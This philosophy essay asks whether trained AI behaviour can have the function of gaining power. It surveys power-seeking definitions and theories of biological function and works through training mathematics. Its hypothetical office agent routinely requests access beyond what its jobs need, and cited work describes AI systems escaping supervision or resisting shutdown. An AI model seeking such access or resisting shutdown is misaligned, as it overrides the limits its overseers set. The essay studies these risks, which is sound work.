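# Selected-effect accounts of function applied to AI power-seeking

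## What it means to ask whether an AI's behavior is for gaining power

In philosophy of biology, the *function* of an organism's part or behavior is what it is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, and nearly everyone agrees that pumping is its function and the noise is a by-product. The selected-effects theory, a well-known account of why this is so, says that a trait's function is the effect that explains why natural selection kept the trait. On this theory, pumping is the heart's function because animals have hearts today as a result of their ancestors' hearts pumping blood, and the heart doesn't need to want anything.

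We can ask the same question about trained AI systems. Training also keeps what works, and some of the resulting behavior brings a system money, computing resources, access to other machines or influence over people. AI safety researchers call much of this behavior power-seeking. The best-known argument for worrying about it is that power helps with almost any objective, so capable systems will tend to seek power whatever their objectives are. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out this argument premise by premise. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that its leading versions succeed, and explains why in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Both writers, though, mostly consider systems that have goals and seek power as a means to them. The selected-effects theory also raises the question of whether a behavior is for gaining power if training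 reinforced it because it gained power, even though the system may never represent power as a goal.

### How training shapes behavior

These AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers shape this behavior through training rather than writing it by hand. The first stage is pretraining, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as showing a model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. For a language model, the task is mostly predicting the next word. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task.

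In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm changes the weights so that higher-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The score, called the reward, may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automated check, such as whether a piece of code works. The algorithm alters the model's *policy*, the rule stored in the weights that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If a policy begins a certain kind of task in one of two ways, each half the time, and the first way tends to score better, then after enough rounds the policy will nearly always begin that way.

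The word "reward" is misleading here because the reward is a number that the training algorithm uses, not something the model receives and likes, as a dog does a biscuit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes it as a score on the model's own outputs that makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) take seriously the possibility that a model could come to represent its reward and act for the sake of it, but the procedure works whether or not that happens.

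Developers then often turn the model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, a file system and some form of memory, so that it can carry out a job over many steps.

### What power is

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with most things a person might want to do, while a physically restrained person has very little power.

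They also give the idea a number. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world made of separate states, in each of which an agent picks an action that leads (perhaps by chance) to a next state. Give every state a reward at random. Work out how well an agent could do from its present position if it acted perfectly for those rewards, and then average over all the ways the rewards might have fallen. In symbols, for a state *s*:

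POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from *s*, γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over random rewards. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*), the reward of the agent's current state, because the agent has no control over being there. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

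Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has only one possible future, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can either stay where it is for good or move to one other state and stay there can take the better of two draws, so its power is 2/3.

Tarsney's simplest definition of power, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), does not use an average. One position confers at least as much power as another if the agent can bring about from the first every probability distribution over outcomes that it could bring about from the second. Tarsney grants that this demanding test leaves most real choices unranked, because most choices make some outcomes possible and rule out others. The test does suit simpler cases, such as an agent that gains wider access to a computer system with no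 new restrictions and can therefore do everything it could do before and more.

*Power acquisition* is any behavior that increases a system's power, whatever its cause. People disagree about what else must be true of the behavior for it to count as *power-seeking*.

### Three kinds of definition

The wordings in use can be roughly grouped by whether applying them requires examining the system's conduct, the consequences of its actions, or its motives. This grouping is only an organizing device. The authors do not present themselves as three camps, and several of their wordings fit more than one group.

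Behavioral definitions of power-seeking describe a pattern of conduct. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) count an AI system as power-seeking when it tries to acquire resources, escape supervision or avoid being shut down in ways that go "beyond what is necessary" for its job. They put language models in charge of a Linux machine, set the minimum access each task required, and had other language models flag anything above that minimum, whether or not the model under test had voiced an intention. Across 2,800 tasks, after correcting for the judges' errors, they estimated a power-seeking rate between 0 and about 5 percent for each of seven models. The judges tended to flag too much at first, partly because it is often unclear what a task requires.

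Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe power-seeking more loosely, as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources that help a system achieve its goals, whatever they are. Their example is a system that runs a company's supply chain, lines up backup suppliers and resists shutdown at busy times. They write that none of this requires the system to "want" power in a human sense. But even definitions based on conduct can imply a motive. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an auditing tool whose entry for power-seeking covers models "attempting to gain" capabilities, resources or influence, and it is hard to say what an attempt is without saying something about the system's goals.

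Causal definitions of power-seeking don't refer to motive. For Turner and colleagues, an action "seeks power" if it leads to states in which the agent has more power. Formally, one action seeks more power than another if the average power of the states it may lead to is at least as high. Applying this definition requires a model of the environment and a way of measuring power, but no facts about what goes on inside the agent.

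On a motivational definition, a system seeks power only if it acts because it wants power or plans for it. Carlsmith describes "active efforts" by an AI system to gain and maintain power in ways its designers did not intend, arising from problems with its objectives. He contrasts this with an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns. That system does harm, but it isn't trying to gain or keep control. Ngo and colleagues treat power-seeking as a strategy for reaching goals that a policy represents internally, meaning that it consistently chooses its behavior by predicting whether some favored set of outcomes will follow. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, likewise treat it as a sub-goal that the system adopts to carry out its task. Some tests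 look for the motive in a model's statements about itself. In *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from a model's context into its weights, a second model grades answers for signs of a "desire to become more powerful".

Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Evidence about the consequences of having power therefore doesn't establish that an agent is motivated to seek it.

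### The office agent

Suppose a company trains a language-model agent to do office work, such as reconciling invoices or moving records between databases. An automatic check at the end of each training job decides whether the agent earns a reward. The agent starts every job with narrow permissions and sometimes fails because it can't open a locked folder. Early in training, it occasionally starts a job by asking the administrator for wider access, perhaps because its pretraining text included many office workers who do the same. The administrator usually agrees. Jobs that start with this request succeed more often, so the training algorithm makes the request more likely. By the end of training, the agent routinely asks for wider access before it has found out what the job needs.

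There is no evidence that the agent's request involves a concept of power. A language model can no doubt write a paragraph about power when asked, but no test connects that ability with what this agent does at the start of a job. Carlsmith describes a real case that is roughly similar, an OpenAI experiment in which simulated agents playing hide-and-seek learned to seize and lock movable blocks and ramps, although they were rewarded only for hiding and finding. He adds that it is unclear how much planning to ascribe to them.

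Each kind of definition is awkward to apply to the office agent. By the standard of Azarm and colleagues, whether its request for wider access counts as power-seeking depends on the job. The request counts as safe when the job involves a locked folder, because the access is necessary, but the same request from the same weights is power-seeking when the job needs nothing extra. Judging the habit as a whole, say by how often the extra access goes unused, would be an improvement. It still would not explain why the agent asks, which the company needs to know before it decides what to do about it.

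Under the causal definition of Turner and colleagues, the agent's request for access counts as power-seeking. The definition averages over possible results, so even a request that the administrator sometimes refuses leads to more power than starting work at once. But the definition also covers accidents. If the agent mistypes a setting while tidying a shared drive and so opens the payroll files to itself, that action also leads to a state of higher power. Turner and colleagues don't need to distinguish the two actions, since their theorems are about which actions are best under most reward functions. Anyone who wants to understand this agent does, because training produced the request as a result of the access it brought, while the typing error was an accident.

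The agent's request for access probably doesn't count as power-seeking under the motivational definitions. A habit triggered at the start of every job need not involve predicting outcomes, so it doesn't fit what Ngo and colleagues describe. Asking for access might count as an "active effort", but Carlsmith's wording also requires the effort to come from a faulty objective, and the only identifiable objective is finishing the job, which is what the company wanted. A defender of these definitions can accept this result, since Carlsmith is worried about systems that work against human attempts to stop them, and there is a case for reserving the term for such systems. But the definitions then wrongly group the request with the typing error, even though the agent makes the request because earlier requests got it access.

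### What the request is for

On the selected-effects theory, the request is for gaining access in the same sense that a heart is for pumping blood. Ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and breed, and so hearts exist today. In training, some attempts opened with a request, the request brought access, and attempts with access passed the check more often, so the finished agent makes requests. In both cases, an effect of the trait helps explain why the trait exists. The typing error has no such history. If the agent also begins every request with "Good morning", and the greeting made no difference to the administrator, then the greeting has no function, like the noise a heart makes.

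The position combines ideas from philosophical work on biological function, on deception and on what it takes for an AI system to have goals. Ngo and colleagues come close to it when they note that many real tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce a goal of acquiring them. The position also relies on reinforcement but doesn't assume that the AI has a goal. A request could be for access, which is one form of power, without being for power in general, and neither function would show that the agent as a whole aims at anything.

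Anyone judging such a claim about an actual system therefore has to answer several questions in order, because a mistake on an early one makes the later answers unreliable.

1. Which theory of function is in use? If it is not a historical one, how the request came about may be beside the point.
2. Does training count as selection? It adjusts the weights of one network, whereas natural selection works on a population of animals that breed and die.
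3. If the training history and the designers' intentions point to different functions, which of them settles the matter?
4. Did training keep the request because of the access, or did the request come along with something else that earned the reward? And was the effect that counted access to particular files, or power more broadly?
5. If the request is for gaining access, does it follow that the agent aims at access? A heart has a function and aims at nothing.
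6. Where does the verdict differ from those of the behavioral, causal and motivational definitions, and is the difference worth having?
7. What do experiments on trained models show about whether training selects behavior for the power it brings?
8. What does the verdict predict about the agent after training, for instance in an office where wider access no longer helps to finish the job?

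## Choosing a theory of function

Philosophers have proposed several theories of function, and the choice among them can decide the office agent's case before anyone looks at how the company trained it. On one theory, only natural selection gives a trait a function, so a habit that a neural network acquired in training has none. On another, a part has a function if it helps the system it belongs to do something, whatever the part's history. Anyone judging an AI system therefore needs to choose a theory first, based on how well it handles hearts, wings and habits, because choosing it for the result it gives for the AI would be circular.

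### What a theory of function has to explain

A theory of function has to separate functions from lucky accidents. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) gives the example of a nose, which helps its owner breathe and holds up glasses, though only the first is its function. The theory should draw the same distinction between the office agent's request for access and its "Good morning."

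The theory also has to allow for malfunction. A broken arm still has the functions of an arm even though it can't perform them, and medicine would make little sense if organs couldn't fail at what they are for. Philosophers call this the normative side of function, though it doesn't involve values or ethics. If a new administrator refuses every request the agent makes, we want to be able to say that the requests are still for gaining access and that they are failing.

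Biologists who concluded that zebra stripes deter biting flies thought they were explaining why zebras have stripes. This is puzzling because the stripes come before the deterring, and an effect can't bring about its own cause. The selected-effects theory solves the puzzle by appealing to earlier zebras, which left more offspring because their stripes kept flies off.

Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, adds that a theory should roughly match how scientists and ordinary speakers already use the word "function". Most of the counterexamples below depend on this requirement.

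### Wright's two clauses and the leaking hose

The modern debate began with Larry Wright's article "Functions" (1973), which offered a definition two lines long. The function of X is Z if

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z results from X's being there.

A heart's pumping meets both clauses of Wright's definition, but its thumping noise meets only the second. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright with disposing of the older idea that any contribution to an organism's goals, even a lucky one, is a function. The definition also works for some artifacts, such as chairs, which people make in a certain shape because that shape is comfortable to sit on.

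In *Wright on functions* (1976), Christopher Boorse replied with a counterexample about a laboratory accident. A rubber hose that feeds chlorine gas to a scientist's laser breaks and starts to leak. The scientist notices, but he breathes in the gas and passes out before he can mend the hose. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas results from the break. Both of Wright's clauses hold, so on his account the function of the break is to release gas, which is absurd. Godfrey-Smith adapts Boorse's examples to a small stone that holds up a large rock in a fast stream. The current would carry the stone away if it weren't pinned under the rock, so the stone is there because it holds up the rock.

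Software can have the same fault. Suppose an agent accidentally fills the disk where a company stores its error reports, so the developers never get a report of the problem. The disk stays full because a full disk blocks the report. On Wright's definition, blocking reports is therefore the full disk's function.

The hose, the stone and the disk are single things that happen to keep themselves in place. A newborn animal's heart, by contrast, is there because earlier hearts pumped. Wright's definition also has trouble with malfunction, since a heart too diseased to pump can't be there because it pumps. The obvious fix is to read "because it does Z" as "because things like it did Z in the past", but Wright rejected that reading. Most later repairs adopt it but disagree about what kind of past is needed.

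### Copies, and selection by nature

Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives a rough definition of *proper function*. An item has the proper function F if it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that did F, and it exists because they did F. The properties it copies must also be part of what enabled them to do F. On this definition, the break in the hose and the stone have no function, because neither is a copy of anything.

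Millikan's main argument for defining function by history is that it explains malfunction. A can opener that can't open a can is still a can opener, and a diseased heart is still a heart. The usual reply is that normal hearts pump, but Millikan objects that this doesn't explain why the broken heart belongs to the same category as the working ones. Resemblance can't explain it, since a piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one. Typical behavior can't explain it either, since most mating displays may fail to attract a mate. On her account, the broken item belongs to the category because it shares its ancestry with the working ones.

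Millikan accepts that her theory would give no function to the heart of an exact double of a living person, formed by chance from scattered molecules, even though the heart would pump. This seems wrong to most people. She compares their intuition to mistaking fool's gold for gold, because the double would have all the usual signs of function without having any.

Millikan says that her definition covers learned behavior, but this depends on what counts as a copy. When a rat presses a lever for the hundredth time, the press could be described as a copy of earlier presses that brought food. It could also be described as the product of a single lasting disposition, which learning strengthened while other dispositions faded, so that nothing was copied. Garson thinks the second description is arguably better, and if he is right, the lever press doesn't meet Millikan's condition as it stands. Her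 theory can also give learned behavior a function in another way, because it lets a product derive functions from whatever produced it. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff argues that this part of the theory already accounts for traits that an animal acquires by selection within its lifetime.

Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection selected it. The effect must have helped the organism's ancestors or their relatives to survive and breed, and natural selection must have favored the genes behind the trait as a result. This excludes the hose. It also excludes the lever press, because no gene for pressing levers spread among rats. The rat's general ability to learn has a function on this account, but what the rat learns does not get one directly.

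Neander and Millikan also disagree about what kind of claim they are making, which affects whether it makes sense to apply their theories to AI. Boorse and others objected that William Harvey discovered the function of the heart in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection, so "function" can't mean "selected effect". Millikan answers that she isn't describing what people have in mind. Her definition is meant to identify what functions are, as "water is H₂O" identifies what water is, whatever early users of the word thought. Neander defends conceptual analysis, but the concept she analyzes is the one modern biologists use. If the selected-effects theory is an account of what biologists mean, it is unsurprising that it doesn't mention neural networks, and we can conclude little from the omission. If it picks out a kind of process in the world, researchers can investigate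 whether training is a process of that kind.

### How far back to look

What a trait does can change over evolutionary time. One theory is that feathers first spread among dinosaurs because they kept the animals warm, and only much later because they helped with flying. Ostriches inherited their wings from ancestors that flew, and now use them for balance and display. If all of a trait's past counted equally, keeping warm would be as much the function of a flight feather as flying is.

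Godfrey-Smith therefore restricts a trait's functions to the effects that led recent natural selection to maintain it. This restriction also fits a distinction biologists already draw between explaining how a trait first became established and explaining why it persists.

The restriction matters for the office agent. Pretraining text may explain where its habit of asking came from, but reinforcement learning kept the habit because requests brought access. On Godfrey-Smith's view the later stage is the relevant one, so the habit's function, if it has one, is to gain access rather than to imitate office workers.

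Paul Griffiths suggested that "recent" selection should cover a period long enough for the trait to have started decaying if it had contributed nothing. Universal traits pose a difficulty. Once every animal has a trait, selection has no alternatives to work on, so a strict reading would take the function away from the most successful traits. The agent could run into the same problem near the end of training, when it opens every job with a request and the training algorithm no longer has any other opening to compare. David Buller prefers a weak version of the historical theory that avoids this problem. It requires that the trait's past effects helped ancestors to reproduce, but not that the trait beat a rival.

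In the 1993 article, Godfrey-Smith assumes both selection and lineages of copies, and he openly acknowledges a drawback. The philosopher Fred Dretske had argued that a state inside an animal can acquire the function of indicating something, such as the presence of food, when learning recruits it to cause a movement because it indicates that thing. This fits Wright's formula but not Millikan's, since it is hard to see the inner state as one of a line of copies. Requiring copies therefore excludes Dretske's case, but Wright's formula without that requirement also admits the hose example. The following year, Godfrey-Smith suggested that reinforced behavior could have functions after all, because reinforcement retains some behaviors and lets others die out.

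### Garson's survivors

Garson drops the copying requirement. Synapses, the connections between brain cells, don't reproduce, but they do compete. When experimenters covered one eye of a newborn kitten, most cells in its visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye over the next few months. Kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept the ordinary pattern, in which most cells respond to either eye, so disuse alone can't explain the change. The synapses carrying signals from the open eye must have displaced the others. Garson holds that the surviving synapses have the function of carrying visual information because carrying it is why they survived.

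On his generalized theory, a trait's function is any activity that caused the trait to reproduce more, or last longer, than its alternatives in a population. The original reason for accepting the selected-effects theory was that it separates functions from accidents, allows for malfunction and explains why a trait exists. It does all of that for traits that merely outlast their rivals, so he sees no principled reason to require reproduction. His argument doesn't rest on a likeness between brains and evolution.

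The condition covers trial-and-error learning, whether or not a lever press counts as a copy. Garson's example is a baby that learns that a particularly piercing cry is more likely to fetch its father, and keeps crying that way. But he doesn't think that learning always creates functions. Under Hebb's rule, a cell that often activates another becomes more likely to do so again. If no other connection loses out, Garson sees no selection and therefore no new function. Anyone who applies his theory to an AI system has to find the alternatives that lost, not just show that training made the behavior stronger.

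The theory seems to assign functions to rocks. Waves wear down the soft rocks on a beach faster than the hard ones, and eventually only hard ones remain. They lasted longer because they were hard, yet a rock's hardness isn't for anything, and a rock that crumbles hasn't malfunctioned. Garson first answered that the members of a population must affect one another's chances of survival, whereas each rock on the beach erodes independently. Neander then offered the counterexample of a pile of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson added that each member must interact with many others, not only its neighbors, and critics responded with two more counterexamples, a rockfall and a rock tumbler.

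In a later paper, Garson concedes that these replies failed and changes the definition, building on Peter Schulte's suggestion that the members of a population must compete. A population now consists of individuals of the same type that use common resources, where one individual's use of a resource affects the others' prospects by changing how much they can use it. Animals that drink from the same pool qualify, whether they compete for the water or help one another reach it, because Garson thinks cooperation can connect the members of a population as well as competition can. Rocks in a tumbler don't use resources, so they don't form a population and have no functions.

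Pierrick Bourrat objected that Garson picked the definition of a population that suited him. Ecologists also call the wolves of Idaho a population, whether or not those wolves interact. Garson answers that people choose where to draw Idaho's borders, but whether animals draw on the same resource is a fact about the world, and he wants functions to be facts about the world too. This is a reasonable defense of the general approach, but it doesn't quite dispel the suspicion that he chose his definition to exclude the rocks. A theory that has needed this many amendments may also need another.

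### Shea's stabilized outcomes

Nicholas Shea's definition of function explicitly includes learning. His book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) asks what makes a state inside a system stand for something outside it, and part of his answer is the notion of a *task function*. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and across a range of outside circumstances, and if something has stabilized it. The outcome can be stabilized by natural selection, by its contribution to the organism's own survival, or by learning from feedback, in which the results of earlier behavior make the system more or less likely to repeat that behavior.

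The lever press easily qualifies as a task function, provided the rat can get to the lever from different places and in different conditions. The other historical theories do not require this robustness. If the office agent's request worked only in one fixed wording and with one compliant administrator, it might meet Garson's conditions for a function and still not be a task function.

### Cummins's role functions

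Robert Cummins rejected the assumption that functions are meant to explain why a thing is there. In *Functional Analysis* (1975) he starts from a capacity of a whole system and explains it by breaking it down into simpler capacities of the parts, much as a flow chart does. A part's function is the capacity that this explanation attributes to it. A protozoan, for example, can stay alive in water that keeps seeping into its single cell, partly because a small sac, the contractile vacuole, can expel the excess. Expelling water is therefore the sac's function, regardless of how the sac came to be there.

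If function does not depend on history, one can discover a function without knowing anything about the past. Harvey could therefore discover the function of the heart without knowing about natural selection. Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with their flippers, and digging is a function of the flippers whether or not natural selection ever favored them for it. The heart of Millikan's accidental double has the function of pumping, even though the double has no evolutionary history. This is a practical advantage for studying AI systems, because an outside investigator may have the finished model and no record of its training.

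Role functions handle failure badly. A part must be capable of performing a function to have it in Cummins's sense, so a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping and can't fail at it. Godfrey-Smith thinks we can still say that a heart malfunctions if it can't do something that other hearts do and that figures in the explanation of how bodies work. But Millikan's question about the broken can opener still applies, because something has to make the broken heart count as a heart. Godfrey-Smith's proposal would also be little use with the office agent. If every administrator refuses every request, there are no working cases to compare the failures with, and on Cummins's account the request is no longer for access. On a historical account, it is still for access even though it no longer gets it.

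Role functions are also too easy to assign. Clouds produce rain, and rain keeps soil moist, so in an explanation of the water cycle the function of clouds is to make rain. Millikan accepts that clouds function *as* rain producers but denies that making rain is their purpose. Tugby proposes to limit role functions to contributions to a system's goals. That may work in biology, but here it would require first deciding whether the AI has goals, and the point of asking about function is to see how far one can get without deciding that.

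Godfrey-Smith thinks both kinds of function are real and should be kept strictly apart, and Garson largely agrees. Selected-effect functions explain why something is there, while role functions describe what it does. The easiest mistake is to confuse them. For example, someone might show that access helps the agent finish its jobs, which is a role function, and then conclude that training produced the request for the sake of access. That conclusion is a claim about history and needs its own evidence.

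### Are functions causes rather than effects?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, think that every selected-effects theory has the order of explanation backwards, because selection preserves what was already functioning. They describe natural selection as a passive filter that does no physical work and has nothing to filter until organisms have kept themselves alive and produced more offspring than can survive. They locate function in this work of self-maintenance and reproduction. For instance, a mammal's metabolism replaces the heat that escapes through its skin, and this is functional while it is happening because it holds off the decay that would otherwise set in.

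They add that the selected-effects theory leads to a regress. If pumping is the heart's function because selection favored earlier hearts, and selection required those hearts to be functioning already, then we have to ask where their function came from, and so on.

They direct two further objections only at "bare" versions of the theory, in which a trait just has to be a copy of things that had the same effect. The redness of heart muscle passes from parent to offspring as reliably as the pumping does, so inheritance alone can't distinguish the function from the color. A version that requires the trait to have been selected *for* the effect can distinguish them, since redness made no difference to which hearts survived.

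The regress can also be answered, because Millikan's condition requires only that earlier hearts *pumped*, whether or not pumping was their function. The first structure that pushed fluid around a body did so without having that function. Its descendants had the function because they existed as a result of what it did. A brand-new trait therefore has no function at first, however useful it is, and defenders of the theory accept this. A selected-effects theorist can also agree that the hearts did all the physical work, since the claim was only that their having done it explains why there are hearts today. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, goes further and argues that selected functions help explain how bodies operate, even though being a selected function doesn't itself do any physical work.

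The remaining disagreement is mostly about which question a theory of function should answer. García-Valdecasas and Deacon want to know what keeps an organism going. Selection history explains that only indirectly, but it directly explains what the company with the office agent wants to know, which is why its agent keeps asking for access. On García-Valdecasas and Deacon's theory, the agent's requests probably have no function, because a neural network does no work to maintain itself; the company pays for the electricity and replaces the broken hardware.

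### The conditions compared

| Theory | What gives a trait its function | Can a learned trait have one? | Can it malfunction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | It is there because of an effect that it has | Yes, but so can a leak in a hose | Only with difficulty |
| Millikan | It copies earlier items and exists because of what they did | Yes, if repeating a behavior is copying it | Yes |
| Neander | Natural selection favored it for the effect | Not directly | Yes |
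| Godfrey-Smith | The effect maintained it under recent selection | Not on the strict 1993 version; yes on the later one | Yes |
| Garson | The activity made it out-reproduce or outlast alternatives in a population that shares resources | Yes, if alternatives lost out | Yes |
| Shea | The system produces the outcome robustly, and selection, survival or feedback stabilized it | Yes | Yes |
| Cummins | It contributes now to a capacity of the whole system | Yes, whatever its history | Disputed |
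| García-Valdecasas and Deacon | It is work that keeps the organism from running down | Yes, in a living thing | They say so |

Neander's condition rules out a selected-effect function for the agent's request, and García-Valdecasas and Deacon's theory rules out a function of any kind. Wright's and Cummins's definitions probably allow one, but Wright's would also give the full disk a function, and Cummins's would leave the company without an explanation of why the agent asks. The theories of Millikan, Garson and Shea leave the question open, as does Godfrey-Smith's if it is extended to reinforced behavior. For Millikan, the answer depends on whether each request is a copy of earlier ones. For Shea, it depends on whether reward counts as feedback and the result is robust, and for Garson, on whether the agent's possible ways of starting a job compete for something they share. Garson's condition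 is the best one to try first because it does not require deciding what counts as a copy, and it is definite enough that a training method could fail to meet it.

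## Deciding whether training counts as selection

On the theories of Millikan, Garson and Shea, the office agent's request for access has a function only if training kept the request in the way the theory requires. Saying that training "selects" behavior doesn't settle this, because in a loose sense a sieve also selects large stones. We need to know which features of natural selection each theory depends on, and whether reinforcement learning has them.

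### Five elements that evolution and learning share

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) breaks natural selection and learning from feedback into the same five elements, and the office agent's training has all of them.

| Element | Natural selection in zebras | The office agent's reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| An entity with features that can persist or change | A population, with stripes more or less common in it | One network, with its weights and its habits, such as asking for access |
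| An environment | Grassland with biting flies | The company's folders, its databases and its administrator |
| Inputs to the entity | The conditions that each generation meets | The job description and whatever the agent reads as it works |
| Outputs with effects | Striped coats, which keep flies off | Messages and commands, including the request, which brings access |
| Feedback that decides which features persist | The number of offspring | The score from the automatic check, which the algorithm turns into a change of weights |

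Butlin admits that the analogy "is not perfect". He adds that the ability to learn has a function of its own, because it is a product of natural selection or of an engineer's design. He thinks this should make us more confident that what learning produces can have functions too.

The five elements alone can't settle the question, because Boorse's leaking hose seems to have them too. The leak is a feature that can persist or stop, the scientist's approach is an input, the gas is an output, and his collapse is the feedback that leaves the leak in place. Butlin doesn't offer the list as a complete test. Like Shea, he counts natural selection and learning from feedback as two separate sources of function, because both can build complex adaptations over many rounds and both let a system bring about an outcome robustly, whereas a leak does neither. This is a reasonable way to exclude the hose,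 but it assumes from the start that learning is a source of function. A skeptic will want to see what the training algorithm does that resembles selection.

### The weight update as a covariance

Policy-gradient methods are the simplest family of reinforcement learning algorithms for this purpose. Take an agent that performs a single action and then has it scored. Let π(*a*) be the probability that it takes action *a*, and *r*(*a*) the reward for that action. The agent's average reward is

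*J* = Σ π(*a*) *r*(*a*),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. The algorithm tries to raise *J* by adjusting the weights, so it needs the gradient ∇*J*, a list of slopes that gives, for each weight, how fast *J* rises as that weight increases. The rewards don't depend on the weights, and therefore

∇*J* = Σ *r*(*a*) ∇π(*a*).

The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the original quantity divided by that quantity. So ∇π(*a*) = π(*a*) ∇log π(*a*), which gives

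∇*J* = Σ π(*a*) *r*(*a*) ∇log π(*a*) = E[*r* ∇log π].

E is an average over the actions that the agent takes, and the algorithm can estimate it by letting the agent make many attempts.

Probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the weights are. If a change in some weight makes one action more likely, it must make others less likely by the same total, so the slopes ∇π(*a*) add up to zero. This means that E[∇log π] = 0. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and one of the averages here is zero. Hence

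∇*J* = Cov(*r*, ∇log π).

Training raises a weight if doing so would favor the actions that earn more reward than the others. If every attempt passed the check, reward wouldn't vary, the covariance would be zero, and the weights would stay the same on average, however high the reward. An action can become more likely only if some alternative earns less. Garson's reason for finding no selection in Hebb's rule therefore doesn't apply to the policy gradient.

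### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. His paper dealt with genetics, but he described it as applying "a new mathematical treatment of selection in general", a phrase that *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) quotes.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning in language models. Their population is every pairing of a prompt with an answer, and each pair's share of the population is the probability that it comes up. Each pair gets a score *s* for some trait. For the office agent, *s* could be 1 if an attempt opens with a request for access and 0 if it doesn't, so the average score *T* is the proportion of jobs that begin with a request.

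A training step multiplies the probability of each pair by some factor ω. The new probabilities must still add up to 1, so the average of ω is 1. The score of a pair may itself change, from *s* to *s* + Δ*s*. The change in the average is then

Δ*T* = E[ω(*s* + Δ*s*)] − E[*s*]

= E[ω*s*] − E[*s*] + E[ωΔ*s*]

= Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ωΔ*s*].

The last step holds because ω averages 1. In biology, ω is relative fitness, an individual's number of offspring divided by the average. The covariance is the part of the change due to selection, and the remaining term, transmission, is the part due to differences between parents and offspring.

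Transmission is zero for anything visible in the text of an answer, because an answer that contains a request contains it no matter which version of the model wrote it. Traits inside the network are harder to track, because a later version may store the same concept in a different pattern of activity. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by training only the layers above the one they were measuring, and their estimates closely followed the changes they measured directly.

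We can't show that a training run selects anything by showing that it satisfies the Price equation, because the equation is an identity. The factor ω is the new probability divided by the old one, so the equation would still hold if an engineer altered the weights by hand or a faulty disk corrupted them slightly. Farzulla (2026), in *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, warns that an explanation becomes circular if we observe what survived and then call whatever was responsible "fitness". The covariance in the policy gradient is better evidence of selection because the algorithm computes the change in the weights from the rewards. We still need to connect this covariance to the one in the Price equation by showing that an action's reward determines how its share grows.

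### Two ways to open a job

Suppose the agent begins a job by asking for access, with probability *p*, or by starting work immediately, with probability 1 − *p*. Asking earns *d* more reward on average. A single weight θ determines *p*, with *p* = e^θ / (1 + e^θ).

The slope of the log-probability is 1 − *p* for asking and −*p* for starting at once. Multiplying each slope by its probability and its reward, and adding, gives a covariance of *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. Plain gradient ascent moves θ at that rate (times a step size, which we can set to 1). Since *p* itself rises by *p*(1 − *p*) for each unit of θ, the proportion of jobs that open with a request changes at the rate

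*p*²(1 − *p*)²*d*.

A variant known as the *natural gradient* measures the size of a step by how much it changes the agent's behavior and not by how far it moves the weights. To do this it divides the slope by the Fisher information, the average of the squared slopes of the log-probability. Here that is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). The weight θ then moves at the rate *d*, and the proportion of requests changes at the rate

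*p*(1 − *p*)*d*.

In the replicator equation, a standard model of selection in biology, a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its share times the amount by which its fitness exceeds the average. If we replace fitness with reward, the average is *d*(1 − *p*) below the reward for asking, so the share of requests grows at *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. The natural gradient gives the same formula. This growth rate is also the covariance between reward and the trait of opening with a request, so reward here has the role that fitness has in the Price equation.

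Plain gradient ascent changes behavior in the same direction and stops under the same conditions, when one opening has taken over completely or when the two do equally well. The extra factor slows the growth of rare habits. Under the replicator equation, a request that opens 1 job in 100 takes about as long to reach 2 in 100 as it would to go from 10 to 20 in 100. Under plain gradient ascent, the first change takes nearly eight times as long as the second. The result of this kind of training therefore depends heavily on which habits pretraining made common.

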